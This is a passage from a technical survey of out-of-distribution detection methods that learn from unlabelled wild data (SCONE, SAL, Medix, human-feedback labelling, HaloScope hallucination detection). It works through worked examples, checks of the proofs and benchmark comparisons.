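| Defocus blur | 94.76 | 94.86 | 0.88 | 11.19 |

Across all 19 corruption types, SCONE raises mean accuracy on corrupted images from 81.7% to 90.3%, but it also raises mean FPR95 from 1.6% to 7.6%. The main result uses Gaussian noise, which gives the largest improvement. For defocus blur, SCONE accepts many more outliers and barely improves accuracy.

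Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. In a set of 10,000 images with the default proportions, 5,000 are noisy and 1,000 are outliers. On this set, SCONE labels about 1,600 more noisy images correctly than WOODS but accepts about 88 more outliers. WOODS is preferable only if accepting an outlier is more than 18 times as harmful as mislabelling a noisy image.

With artificial snow instead of noise, SCONE labels about 138 more images correctly and accepts 108 more outliers. The break-even point falls to about 1.3, so SCONE comes out ahead only if accepting an outlier is less than about 1.3 times as bad as mislabelling an image of a known class. Many developers would consider mistaking a deer for a car worse than that. This calculation is a little unfair to SCONE because it ignores how many snowy cars each detector rejects.

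The two goals don't always conflict. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothes as outliers, SCONE raised accuracy on corrupted digits from 88.10% to 96.51% and cut FPR95 from 0.194% to 0.017%. Clothes look so different from digits that the detector had plenty of room for a margin.

A developer should also compare SCONE with detectors that need no log. Over the five outlier sets in the first table, its FPR95 averages 19.3%, compared with 32.9% for the energy score without wild data. On the cropped scenes, however, the plain energy score does better, at 8.26% versus 10.23%. (This is the comparison whose caption swaps π_c and π_s.)

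### A proof for two classes

Bai and colleagues also prove, as Proposition 3.1, that a large enough margin protects covariate-shifted images in a simplified setting. The classifier has two classes, say car and bicycle, and computes a single number f(x), which is positive for a car and negative for a bicycle. The two logits are f/2 and −f/2, so the energy is

E(x) = −log [exp(f(x)/2) + exp(−f(x)/2)]

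The proof assumes that every familiar image has the correct label and an energy below η. It also assumes that each snowy image lies within a distance δ of a familiar image of the same class, measured in a fixed feature space, and that f changes by at most L per unit of that distance.

The argument for a car goes as follows:

1. The sum of exponentials is at most 2 exp(|f(x)|/2). If the energy of a sunny car is below η, the sum exceeds exp(−η), so f(x) > −2η − 2 log 2.
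2. Moving from the sunny car to the snowy one lowers f by at most Lδ. For the snowy car x_c, this gives f(x_c) > −2η − 2 log 2 − Lδ.
3. The right-hand side is positive, and the label is therefore correct, if η < −log 2 − Lδ/2.

With L = 4 and δ = 1, the margin η must be below −2.69. At η = −3, f is above 4.61 for the sunny car and above 0.61 for the snowy car, so both get the right label. At η = −2, the proof guarantees only that f is above 2.61 for the sunny car, so f for the snowy car could fall to −1.39 and the car could be mislabelled as a bicycle.

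According to the proposition, the detector also accepts the snowy car. It does, but it accepts every other input too, including deer, whatever the margin. For any value of f, the sum of the two exponentials is at least 2, so the energy never exceeds −log 2, or about −0.69, and the detector rejects only energies above zero. The result supports the claim about classification but is not evidence about whether SCONE can reject outliers.

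The proof's last energy bound also contains a small error. It puts the snowy car's energy at or below η + log 2, which is −2.31 in the example with η = −3. But a snowy car with f = 0.62 meets all the conditions and has an energy of −0.74. The bound needs an extra Lδ/2. The conclusion still holds, since no energy in this setting can be positive.

Letting the two logits vary freely would make rejection possible, but it would invalidate the first step. For example, logits of 5.01 and 5.00 give an energy of about −5.7 but hardly any preference between the classes. A strict enough cap on classification loss could restore the gap between the logits, though the proof doesn't use one. A developer also can't easily calculate the right η from the formula, because L and δ are hard to measure for a real network and real snow.

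### How well artificial noise represents natural change

In these experiments, the log and the test contain the same type of corruption, which is the covariate-shift version of the stationary setting. This assumption is generous, because a car that records snow in January may meet fog and low sun in March. The experiments don't show whether a margin chosen for snow helps in those conditions.

Gaussian noise is also simpler than weather, because it changes the pixels of an image but leaves the objects where they are. Real snow covers number plates, hides the edges of the road and changes which vehicles people drive. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats each corruption as a separate family because the risks and the best response can differ within the same type of shift.

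PACS is a somewhat harder test, with the same seven categories shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. SCONE averaged 86.4% accuracy over the four styles, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training, but did worse than ordinary training on sketches (77.3% versus 79.1%). The average gain is much smaller than on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and the mixed results resemble those of adaptation on WILDS.

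*OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a remote-sensing benchmark, showed that existing detectors also often reject known classes under other natural covariate shifts. Randomly altering the training images helped with some shifts.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) detects outliers under covariate shift at test time using two prototypes, or reference points. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) examines whether existing detectors can recognise covariate shift without labelled examples of it.

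### Grouping images by similarity

An image of a car in snow shares its class with an image of a car in sunshine and its weather with an image of a bicycle in snow. Whether a network can label it correctly depends on which similarity is stronger. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) formalises this idea by treating the same three-part mixture as a graph.

Each point in the graph is an image, and the link between two images is strong if random alterations, such as cropping or changing the colours, can easily make them look alike. Labelled images of the same class get an additional link. The method computes the main eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths, which describe the graph's largest groups, and uses them as features for every image.

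Wang and Li work through an example with five kinds of image, adapted here to driving: a sunny car, a sunny bicycle, a snowy car, a snowy bicycle and a deer. Altering an image gives the same class in different weather with probability α, and a different class in the same weather with probability β. (This α is not the cap on rejected images.) Both are small compared with ρ, the probability that class and weather stay the same. The deer has almost no links to the others.

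Two of the eigenvectors have eigenvalues of about 1 and separate the deer from the vehicles. The next two compete for third place:

- The one that separates cars from bicycles has an eigenvalue of 1 − 4β/ρ.
- The one that separates sun from snow has an eigenvalue of 1 − 4.5α/ρ.

If the method keeps three eigenvectors, the one that separates cars from bicycles is among them when 9α/8 > β. With ρ = 1, α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, the class eigenvalue is 0.68 and the weather eigenvalue is 0.55, so the features distinguish cars from bicycles in any weather. At β = 0.12, the class eigenvalue drops to 0.52 and the weather eigenvector takes third place, so a snowy car and a snowy bicycle have identical features. Without labels, the condition would be α > β, so labels make it slightly easier to satisfy in this example.

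The example shows why the choice of alterations matters, but its sharp condition comes partly from keeping only three eigenvectors. With a fourth, the features would capture both class and weather, and the problem would disappear. In the failure case, the sunny car and the sunny bicycle also get identical features, so the classifier could not tell them apart even though they are its own training images. WOODS fails differently because it remains accurate on clean images.

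If the deer is standing in the snow, it is linked to the snowy vehicles. Wang and Li show that three eigenvectors are then always enough to classify the snowy vehicles correctly. The deer may become easier or harder to separate from the sunny vehicles, depending on α and β.

For real images, a neural network learns features using a loss that pulls linked images together and pushes random pairs apart. Wang and Li trained it for 1,000 epochs, fine-tuned it on the labelled images, and then scored each input by its distance from the nearest familiar images. On the CIFAR-10 mixtures, average accuracy on noisy images was about 84.1%, the same as for SCONE, while accuracy on clean images was 1.6 points lower. Average FPR95 was 11.0%, compared with 19.3% for SCONE, but on Places365 it was worse, at 40.97% compared with 37.56%.

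On ImageNet-100 the method improved on SCONE in both respects, with 72.58% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 21.00%. Wang and Li also tested it on Office-Home, where the new conditions are different styles of picture, such as clip art instead of photographs. The share of outliers it accepted was on average 11.3 percentage points lower than for Anna, the best earlier method in their comparison by that measure. Its accuracy on known classes was higher than Anna's for some pairs of styles and lower for others. When the style changed from artistic images to clip art, for example, its accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 61.4% for Anna.

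### Asking people to label a few images

A person can usually tell a snowy car from a deer at a glance. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore spend a small labelling budget on the log. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score each wild image by how differently it would change the classifier's weights compared with the labelled images.
2. Show the images with the highest scores to a person, who picks a known class or "none of these".
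3. Train the classifier on the original labelled images and the newly labelled ones from known classes.
4. At the same time, train a detector to separate the original labelled images from those marked "none of these".

Snowy cars now count as cars in training, so the method does not need to push them outwards and then hold them back with a margin.

The next table shows averages over the five outlier sets, in per cent, except for the number of labels:

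| Method | Labels from the log | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no wild data | 0 | 75.1 | 94.8 | 32.9 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0 | 31.1 | 92.3 | 8.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0 | 41.3 | 94.1 | 12.2 |
| WOODS | 0 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| SCONE | 0 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 19.3 |
| Graph-based features | 0 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 11.0 |
| Human labelling | 1,000 | 89.9 | 94.5 | 4.2 |

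With 1,000 labels, the method does better than SCONE on both tasks without losing accuracy on clean images. At ten seconds per image, the labelling would take less than three hours. The method also clearly improves results on PACS this time, with an average accuracy of 91.3%, though the other methods in that comparison had no labels from the new styles.

Even 100 labels can be enough to outperform SCONE. With textures as outliers, they gave 86.62% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 22.16%, compared with 85.56% and 37.15% for SCONE. Accuracy rose to 89.96% with 500 labels and 91.09% with 2,000, while FPR95 fell to 7.50% and 3.60%.

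Most of this improvement comes from having labels rather than from how the images are chosen. When Bai, Du and colleagues labelled 1,000 images at random, accuracy on noisy images was 89.22% and FPR95 was 9.45%. When they used their own score to choose the images, these improved to 90.31% and 4.91%. Choosing by energy was slightly worse than choosing at random.

A poor selection rule can waste a small budget. Of the 100 highest-scoring images, 57 were noisy and 43 were outliers. The 100 images nearest the boundary of the familiar data included only six outliers, and choosing them gave an FPR95 of 41.72%.

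The theory adds little to this evidence. The bound on classification error in the paper's main text includes twice the largest possible loss, so it holds for any classifier and gives no reason to prefer this one. The experiments also appear to use the datasets' own labels instead of human answers, but a human annotator would sometimes misjudge blurred or dimly lit objects.

Labelling a random sample works well here partly because outliers are common, making up about 10% of the log. A random sample of 1,000 images contains about 100 of them. If outliers made up only 1% of the log, the same size sample would contain about 10, and a good way of finding them would matter much more.

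## Filtering outliers by their gradients

Human labelling works because a person separates the snowy cars from the deer before training. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL, short for "Separate And Learn", which tries to separate the log automatically. A filter first selects the wild images that are probably outliers, called candidate outliers. A detector then trains on the labelled ID images and these candidates. Like WOODS, SAL assumes that the log contains only familiar images and outliers.

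### The steps

An image's gradient gives the rate at which its loss changes with each of the network's weights. If the gradient is long, training on that image would change the classifier a lot. A classifier that already recognises sunny cars has little to learn from another one, but a deer fits none of its classes and may produce a longer gradient. SAL uses this difference as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images.
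2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each labelled image and average the results. This average is the reference gradient. It is usually close to zero, because training stops where the loss has almost stopped falling.
3. Predict a class for each wild image and compute its gradient as if the prediction were correct.
4. Subtract the reference gradient from each wild gradient.
5. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred gradients have the largest sum of squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred gradients.
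6. Score each wild image by τ, the squared projection of its centred gradient onto v.
7. Set a threshold T so that about 95% of the labelled ID images score below it. The wild images above T are the candidate outliers.
8. Train a detector to give positive values to labelled ID images and negative values to candidates.

The network tends to have shorter gradients on images it has trained on, so it is safer to set T on labelled images held out of training.

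Du and colleagues use gradients for the weights of one layer near the output. In their main experiments, each predicted class has its own reference gradient and direction v. Using one direction for all classes works about as well, with an average FPR95 of 1.73% compared with 1.88% for separate directions.

The detector is a single extra layer on top of the classifier's internal features. Its loss averages over the labelled images and the candidates separately, so a small candidate set counts as much as a large labelled one. The network continues to train on classification at the same time.

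### A small case

Real gradients have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the filter works. The table gives five centred gradients. The last column shows what the scores would be if only the three familiar images determined v.

| Image | Centred gradient | Score | Score with v from familiar images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Familiar | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.023 | 0.032 |
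| Familiar | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Outlier | (3, 1) | 10.0 | 0.200 |
| Outlier | (2.8, 1.2) | 9.3 | 0.032 |

When v is computed from all five images, it is about (0.94, 0.35), roughly the direction of the outliers. The outliers contribute more than 99% of the sum of squared projections, so they effectively determine the direction used to detect them. When v is computed from the familiar images alone, it is about (−0.45, 0.89), and the second outlier scores lower than one of the familiar images.

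If outliers are rare enough, they no longer determine the direction of v. Suppose the log repeats the three familiar gradients many times but contains each of the two outliers only once. With 300 familiar images, v is still about (0.95, 0.32), but with 3,000 it turns to (−0.50, 0.87) and the outlier scores drop to 0.41 and 0.13. The highest familiar score is then 0.05, so the outliers still score higher, but by far less than before.

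Outliers can also fail to determine v if their gradients point in different directions. If 100 outliers each have a gradient with a squared length of 10, and these gradients are all perpendicular to one another, their squared projections sum to at most 10 along any direction. Now if 900 familiar images have an average squared projection of just 0.02 along a direction perpendicular to all the outliers' gradients, their squared projections sum to 18 there, and the familiar images determine v. Every outlier then scores zero, even though its gradient is much longer than that of a typical familiar image. If the outliers' gradients had all pointed the same way, their squared projections along that direction would have summed to 1,000.

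Du and colleagues tested a mild form of scatter in simulations where the familiar points formed three clusters. The outliers formed a distant ring around these clusters in one simulation and a single cluster to one side in another. The reported error from familiar points in the selected set was 8.4% for the ring and 6.4% for the single cluster. Points that surround the familiar data don't necessarily have gradients in every direction.

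With textures as outliers and CIFAR-100 as the known classes, averaging the score over several singular vectors slightly worsened detection, although it might seem a good precaution against scatter. FPR95 rose from 5.73% with one vector to 7.78% with six.

Squaring also gives extreme images a lot of influence. An image with a gradient of length 30 counts as much towards v as 90 deer images that score 10 each. An attacker could exploit this, and it is one argument for filters based on medians.

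### Confident outliers and uncertain cars

The filter depends on the classifier's predictions, because the gradient uses the predicted label. For the output layer, the squared length of the gradient is the squared length of the image's feature vector multiplied by

Σ (p_k − t_k)²

where p_k is the probability of class k, and t_k is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. This is what the sum comes to for four images from earlier examples:

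| Image | Logits | Top probability | Σ (p_k − t_k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny car | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 0.0000025 |
| Deer, confident prediction | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | 0.0000025 |
| Snowy car | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.039 |
| Deer, less confident prediction | 2.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The confident deer has the same value as the sunny car, so the filter could distinguish it only by its features, and its feature vector would have to be hundreds of times longer to make up for such a small factor. Gradients in earlier layers are small too, because they depend on the same differences p_k − t_k. The energy score can separate the two images, but the gradient filter will almost certainly miss the deer.

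The snowy car poses the opposite problem. Its gradient is much longer than the confident deer's, so the filter may select it, and the detector would then learn to reject snowy cars. This probably happens in practice, since selecting images by a similar score mostly yielded noisy images of known classes in Bai, Du and colleagues' labelling experiment. A person could relabel those images, but SAL would treat them all as outliers.

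The filter works far less well if random labels replace the predicted ones. Most of the random labels are wrong, so the gradients of familiar images become long as well. When Du and colleagues tried this, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 57.39%.

### What the theorems claim

Theorem 1 bounds the filter's two kinds of error. With probability at least 0.9,

share of familiar wild images selected ≤ 8βR*/T + sampling error

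share of outliers missed ≤ δ + sampling error

Here R* is the optimal ID risk, the lowest average loss the classifier could reach on ID data with any weights. The constant β limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change. If the known classes are easy to learn, R* is small, so familiar images have short gradients and few of them exceed T.

The term δ depends on the discrepancy ζ, a lower limit on the distance between the average gradient on wild data and the average gradient on ID data. Theorem 2 states that δ is zero if

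ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8βR*) + 1.011 √π

Theorem 3 extends the result to the trained detector. The detector's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most the sum of three terms: one that grows with δ, one proportional to (1 − π)R*/(πT), and sampling error. The second term has π in the denominator because wrongly selected familiar images do more harm when there are few real outliers.

The sampling errors fall as the labelled and wild sets grow, but they start out very large. One sampling error in the bound on missed outliers is proportional to √(d/(π²n)), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labelled images. For two million weights, 25,000 labelled images and π = 0.1, the square root is about 89, while the share of missed outliers can't exceed 1. If outliers are ten times rarer, keeping the corresponding term in Theorem 3 the same requires at least ten thousand times as many wild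 images. As with WOODS, the bounds are too loose to guarantee a real network's performance.

The formula for δ also appears to contain a mistake. Suppose there is unlimited data, R* is zero, π = 0.1 and familiar images have gradients of zero. Nine in ten outliers have a gradient of length 1, the rest have one of length 30, and all these gradients point the same way. The average outlier gradient then has length 3.9, so ζ is 0.39. Theorem 2 requires at least 0.32, so δ should be zero. But the outliers score either 1 or 900, so a threshold of 2 misses 90% of them.

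The proof seems to be missing a factor, because it divides each score by M, the largest possible score, but doesn't divide the average score by M. With the correction, δ is small only if the average outlier score is close to M, which is a much stronger requirement. The bound on wrongly selected familiar images doesn't use this step.

### Which conditions a developer can check

Du and colleagues checked the condition on ζ using CIFAR-100 and textures, leaving out the term with R* because it should be close to zero for a large network. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du's doctoral thesis, gives the measured values. The table sets them beside the filtering errors and the final FPR95, both in per cent:

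| π | Measured ζ | Required ζ | Outliers missed | Familiar images selected | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 37 | 3.1 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 30 | 3.7 | 5.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 0.45 | 22 | 4.5 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 20 | 4.7 | 5.64 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 0.96 | 26 | 4.8 | 5.88 |
| 1.0 | 4.18 | 1.01 | 29 | 4.8 | 5.92 |

The measured discrepancy is well above the required value in every row, yet the filter still misses between 20% and 37% of the outliers. Meeting the condition clearly doesn't mean that the filter finds nearly all of them. (The 4.8% in the last row is odd, since at π = 1.0 the wild data contains no familiar images to select.)

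The measured values of ζ are also higher than they should be. Only a share π of the wild data differs from ID data, so the distance between the two average gradients should be proportional to π. If it is 4.18 at π = 1.0, it should be about 0.21 at π = 0.05, slightly below the required 0.23. Instead, the measurements follow the line 0.74 + 3.45π to within 0.03. At π = 0, that line gives a distance of 0.74 with no outliers.

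This is probably because the network has shorter gradients on the labelled images it trained on than on new images of the same classes. If so, a log with no deer could pass the check. A developer can avoid this by comparing the log with held-out labelled images instead.

The classifier's average loss on held-out labelled images also gives a rough upper limit on R*, and about 5% of those images should score above T. But a developer can't easily work out β or M for a real network, and wild data gives only a lower bound on π. The share of outliers that the filter has missed can't be estimated from unlabelled data, so somebody has to label a random sample of the log.

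### Results on CIFAR

Du and colleagues used the same set-up as WOODS, with π = 0.1 and the stationary setting. The figures below are FPR95 percentages for CIFAR-100 models. SAL's results table lists its strongest competitor as WOODS, but the numbers are from the variant with a separate detection head. The GradNorm column shows SAL with a different filter.

| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure, no filter | SAL with GradNorm filter | WOODS, separate head | SAL |
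|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.57 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 0.93 | 5.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 3.83 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Textures | 27.89 | 50.39 | 9.12 | 5.73 |
| Places (Places365) | 60.24 | 62.07 | 29.58 | 3.53 |
| Average | 18.89 | 23.84 | 7.80 | 1.88 |

SAL has the lowest FPR95 on every set, but almost 90% of its average advantage over WOODS comes from Places365. On house numbers and both sets of scenes, WOODS already accepts at most about one outlier in a thousand, so SAL has little room to improve on it.

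On CIFAR-10, SAL averages 0.71% and WOODS 3.77%. SAL also outperforms WOODS on CIFAR-100 with two other network designs, averaging 5.13% compared with 11.59% for ResNet-18, and 1.61% compared with 8.32% for ResNet-34.

Some of the improvement comes with lower classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SAL reaches 73.71%, compared with 75.22% for WOODS and 75.96% for the original classifier. Du and colleagues point out that the original classifier trained on all 50,000 labelled images and SAL on only 25,000. That doesn't explain why SAL is less accurate than WOODS, which they say used the same data as SAL.

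### How much the filter contributes

On CIFAR-100, with textures as outliers, the filter selects 3.7% of the familiar wild images and misses 30% of the outliers. On CIFAR-10, where classification is easier, it selects 1.8% and misses 17%. At the CIFAR-100 rates, the filter would select 700 deer and 333 familiar images from a log of 1,000 deer and 9,000 familiar images, so about a third of the candidates would be wrong.

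The final detector is much better than you would expect from these error rates. On CIFAR-100 textures, it accepts only 5.73% of outliers at the usual threshold. One reason is that the familiar images in its training are all labelled, so they don't include the missed deer. The detector can learn what deer look like from the 700 that the filter found, and recognise others that the filter would have missed.

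To measure the benefit of this second stage, Du and colleagues skipped it and applied the filter's score directly to test images. Average FPR95 was 33.58% on CIFAR-100 and 16.89% on CIFAR-10, far worse than with the trained detector.

They also tried adding the wild images below the threshold to the familiar side. At the error rates above, about 3% of those images would be outliers. Average FPR95 still improved slightly, from 1.88% to 1.72%, but FPR95 on house numbers rose from 0.07% to 1.23%.

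Depending on the score used, filtering can give worse results than not filtering. GradNorm, an earlier detection score, measures the length of a gradient instead of its projection onto v. It computes the gradient by comparing the prediction with equal class probabilities, so familiar images usually have longer gradients than outliers because their predictions tend to be confident. With GradNorm as the filter, SAL averages 23.84%, worse than Outlier Exposure trained on the unfiltered mixture. GradNorm differs from SAL's own score in both the loss and the projection, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two causes the drop.

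The second stage may account for a good part of SAL's advantage over other methods. The next table gives the average FPR95 over the five outlier sets, in per cent, for different outlier shares:

| Outlier share π | Outlier Exposure | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.61 | 9.33 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 18.89 | 7.80 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 18.15 | 8.29 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 14.26 | 6.74 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 7.10 | 3.64 | 1.75 |

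At π = 0.9, nine tenths of the wild images are outliers, so there are few in-distribution images to filter out. SAL still does much better on Places365, with an FPR95 of 2.79% compared with 11.34% for WOODS and 19.78% for Outlier Exposure. Its way of training the detector must therefore help even when there is little to filter. The comparisons don't include the natural control, which is the same detector trained on the labelled images and the whole unfiltered log.

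SAL does worse when π falls from 0.1 to 0.05, as the small case would suggest. On Places365, its FPR95 rises from 3.53% to 6.21%. The experiments don't test π below 0.05, so they don't show when outliers become too rare to control v. A developer can't rely on these results if deer appear in only one image in a thousand.

### New outliers and similar classes

For the non-stationary setting, Du and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with 300K Random Images as the wild outliers and tested them on the usual five test sets. SAL's average FPR95 was 7.50%, lower than the 9.64% for WOODS and 17.92% for Outlier Exposure, but about ten times the 0.71% SAL achieved when the wild outliers matched the test outliers.

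SAL's lead over WOODS is also less clear than in the stationary setting. WOODS has a lower FPR95 on the cropped scenes (1.31% compared with 2.73%) and a slightly higher average AUROC (97.9% compared with 97.5%). The baselines that don't use wild data are also closer to SAL. KNN+, which measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest training images, has an average FPR95 of 10.30% on CIFAR-10. A developer who expects new kinds of outlier would therefore reduce FPR95 by less than three points if they collected a log and used SAL instead.

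The results on CIFAR-100 are less encouraging. In one test, the wild outliers were cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and the test outliers were resized images from the same set. SAL's FPR95 was 43.11%, compared with 19.30% when the two versions were swapped. SAL beat two earlier methods for mixed data in both cases, but accepting 43% of outliers is poor when the main change is how the images were prepared. The test didn't include a run with the same version for both sets of outliers, so some of the error may come from how hard Tiny ImageNet is to separate from CIFAR-100.

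Outliers that resemble the known classes are also harder. The next results are for matching wild and test outliers:

| Known classes | Outliers | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SAL | AUROC, WOODS | AUROC, SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.92 | 24.51 | 93.27 | 95.55 |
| First 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Last 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 41.28 | 29.71 | 89.74 | 93.13 |

SAL accepts between a quarter and a third of these outliers, which is clearly better than WOODS but far above the 1.88% average on more distant images. The AUROC in the last row isn't directly comparable with the 81% for Țifrea and colleagues' ERD, because the two studies used different mixtures and training set-ups.

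### Finding false answers from a language model

A language model in use also produces unlabelled data, in the form of answers that may be true or false. Researchers call a false answer that sounds plausible a hallucination. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, model the answers as a mixture in which a share π are hallucinations, and apply a filter closely related to SAL's:

1. Join each question to the model's answer. Record the vector that represents the last token (a word or part of a word) inside the model, usually at a middle layer.
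2. Subtract the average of these vectors.
3. Find the top k singular vectors. Score each answer by its squared projections onto them, weighting each projection by its singular value.
4. Treat answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true.
5. Train a small network on these guessed labels to classify new answers.

HaloScope uses internal representations where SAL uses gradients. The bigger difference is that, in step 2, SAL takes its reference from clean ID data, while HaloScope averages the mixture itself. HaloScope's filter therefore relies on false answers being rarer than true ones and further from the average.

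The filter selects the answers furthest from the average, so it works only when most answers are true. Suppose each answer is represented by one number, with true answers at 0 and false ones at 10. If eight answers are true and two are false, the average is 2. The squared distance from the average is 4 for each true answer and 64 for each false one, so the filter selects the false answers. With equal numbers of each, every answer scores 25 and the filter can't separate them. If two are true and eight are false, the average is 8 and the scores swap, so the filter selects the true answers. This could happen when a model gets most of a set of hard questions wrong.

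Labelled examples would reveal the problem. HaloScope uses 100 questions with known answers to choose the layer, k and the threshold, although Du and colleagues describe it as needing no human annotation.

They tested it on four question-answering datasets. An answer counted as true if an automatic measure found it similar enough to a reference answer. AUROC here compares true answers with false ones. The results are for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-chat, in per cent:

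| Dataset | HaloScope | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions | 78.64 | 67.95 (adapted CCS) |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 77.40 | 75.96 (lexical similarity) |
| CoQA, conversations about a passage | 76.42 | 74.70 (lexical similarity) |
| TyDi QA, questions about a passage | 94.04 | 80.38 (adapted CCS) |

CCS searches for a direction in the model's representations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Lexical similarity samples several answers to the same question and measures how similar their wording is. HaloScope beats both, but by less than two points on TriviaQA and CoQA. It also needs only one answer per question, so it takes less compute than lexical similarity.

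A classifier trained with true labels reached an AUROC of 81.04% on TruthfulQA, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. But the test set has only about 200 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of around three points. With fewer unlabelled answers, HaloScope scored between 73.0% and 76.1% with no clear trend, and a different random split gave 76.39%. The small gap to the supervised classifier is encouraging, but it could easily be a few points larger.

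As with SAL, performance depends heavily on the quality of the filter. AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 69.13% with the adapted CCS score as the filter and to 65.98% with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the singular vectors carry over to other data. With vectors from TriviaQA, HaloScope reached 76.26% on TruthfulQA, almost as high as with vectors from TruthfulQA itself. But the final classifier was still trained on unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, so the experiment didn't test a finished detector under new conditions. They acknowledge that a drastic shift between the unlabelled and test data affects the method, and leave a more robust version to future work.

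The experiments used LLaMA-2 and OPT, two older model families. *OpenHalDet*, a newer benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), tests 16 detectors, including HaloScope, on 17 datasets with more recent Llama and Qwen models. The benchmark shares authors with SAL, so it isn't fully independent. Li and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends on both the task and the language model. Access to a model's internal representations, which HaloScope requires, raised the best achievable performance but didn't reliably improve results.

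## Filtering by medians, training losses and clusters

SAL squares its scores, so one image with a very long gradient can change the direction that the filter uses for all the others. The developer also sets SAL's threshold on labelled images, without knowing how many outliers will fall below it. Several later filters were designed to avoid one or both of these weaknesses.

### The median gradient

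*Medix*, a method by Abbas and colleagues, starts from the same gradients as SAL but summarises the log by its median. One coordinate of five gradients is enough to show why a median resists outliers:

| Values in one coordinate | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 10 | 1.96 | 0 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0, 10, 10 | 3.94 | 0 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 10, 10, 10 | 5.94 | 10 |

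The median stays at zero until outliers make up more than half of the values, however large they are. Medix uses it as follows:

1. Compute the average ID gradient and the gradient of each wild image, as in SAL.
2. Take the median of the wild gradients separately in each coordinate, and measure its distance from the ID average.
3. For each wild image, work out how much this distance would shrink without that image.
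4. Remove the k images with the largest reductions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reductions are smaller than a tolerance ε.

The removed images are the candidate outliers. Medix then trains a detector on them in the same way as SAL.

Outliers move the median because they change which familiar value is in the middle. Suppose the familiar values in one coordinate follow a normal distribution and every outlier lies far above them. At π = 0.4, the median is 0.97 standard deviations above the familiar centre. At π = 0.1 it is only 0.14 above, and at π = 0.01 it is 0.013 above, about the same as the median's random error in a log of 10,000 images. Medix finds outliers by how much they move the median, so the median's resistance to outliers makes them harder to find.

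Removing a single image can change the median of a coordinate in only three ways, depending on whether the image's value was above, below or at the median. For example, if the ID average is 0 and the values are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, the median is 0.1, and removing either 0.2 or 10 lowers it to 0.05. Medix therefore can't distinguish a familiar image from an extreme outlier in this coordinate, and has to rely on outliers being on the wrong side in many coordinates at once. An attacker gains nothing by submitting an image with an enormous gradient, but Medix also ignores the length of the gradient, which is useful in SAL.

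This property could make Medix much faster. Abbas and colleagues report that filtering about 15,000 images on an A100 graphics processor took 75 minutes with a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91 minutes with a CIFAR-100 one. If the program recomputes the median for every image it leaves out, ten times as many images need about a hundred times as much work per round, so filtering them would take five or six days. Sorting each coordinate once per round would give all the possible medians without recomputing each one.

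A suitable k depends on roughly how many outliers the log contains, which a developer doesn't know. Abbas and colleagues chose k from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000. But a log with 25,000 familiar images and π = 0.1 contains only about 2,800 outliers, so even the smallest k would remove at least 1,200 familiar images in the first round. Abbas and colleagues picked k and ε to maximise detection performance, which required known outliers.

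The published pseudocode for Medix adds removed images to the outlier set only when the next round begins, so an implementation that follows it leaves the final k images in neither group.

### What the Medix theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.2 in the current version of the paper covers an ideal filter, not the step-by-step procedure above. The ideal filter considers every subset of the log that has exactly as many images as there are familiar ones, and keeps the subset whose median is closest to the ID average. With high probability,

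share of familiar images discarded ≤ π/(1 − π) + sampling error

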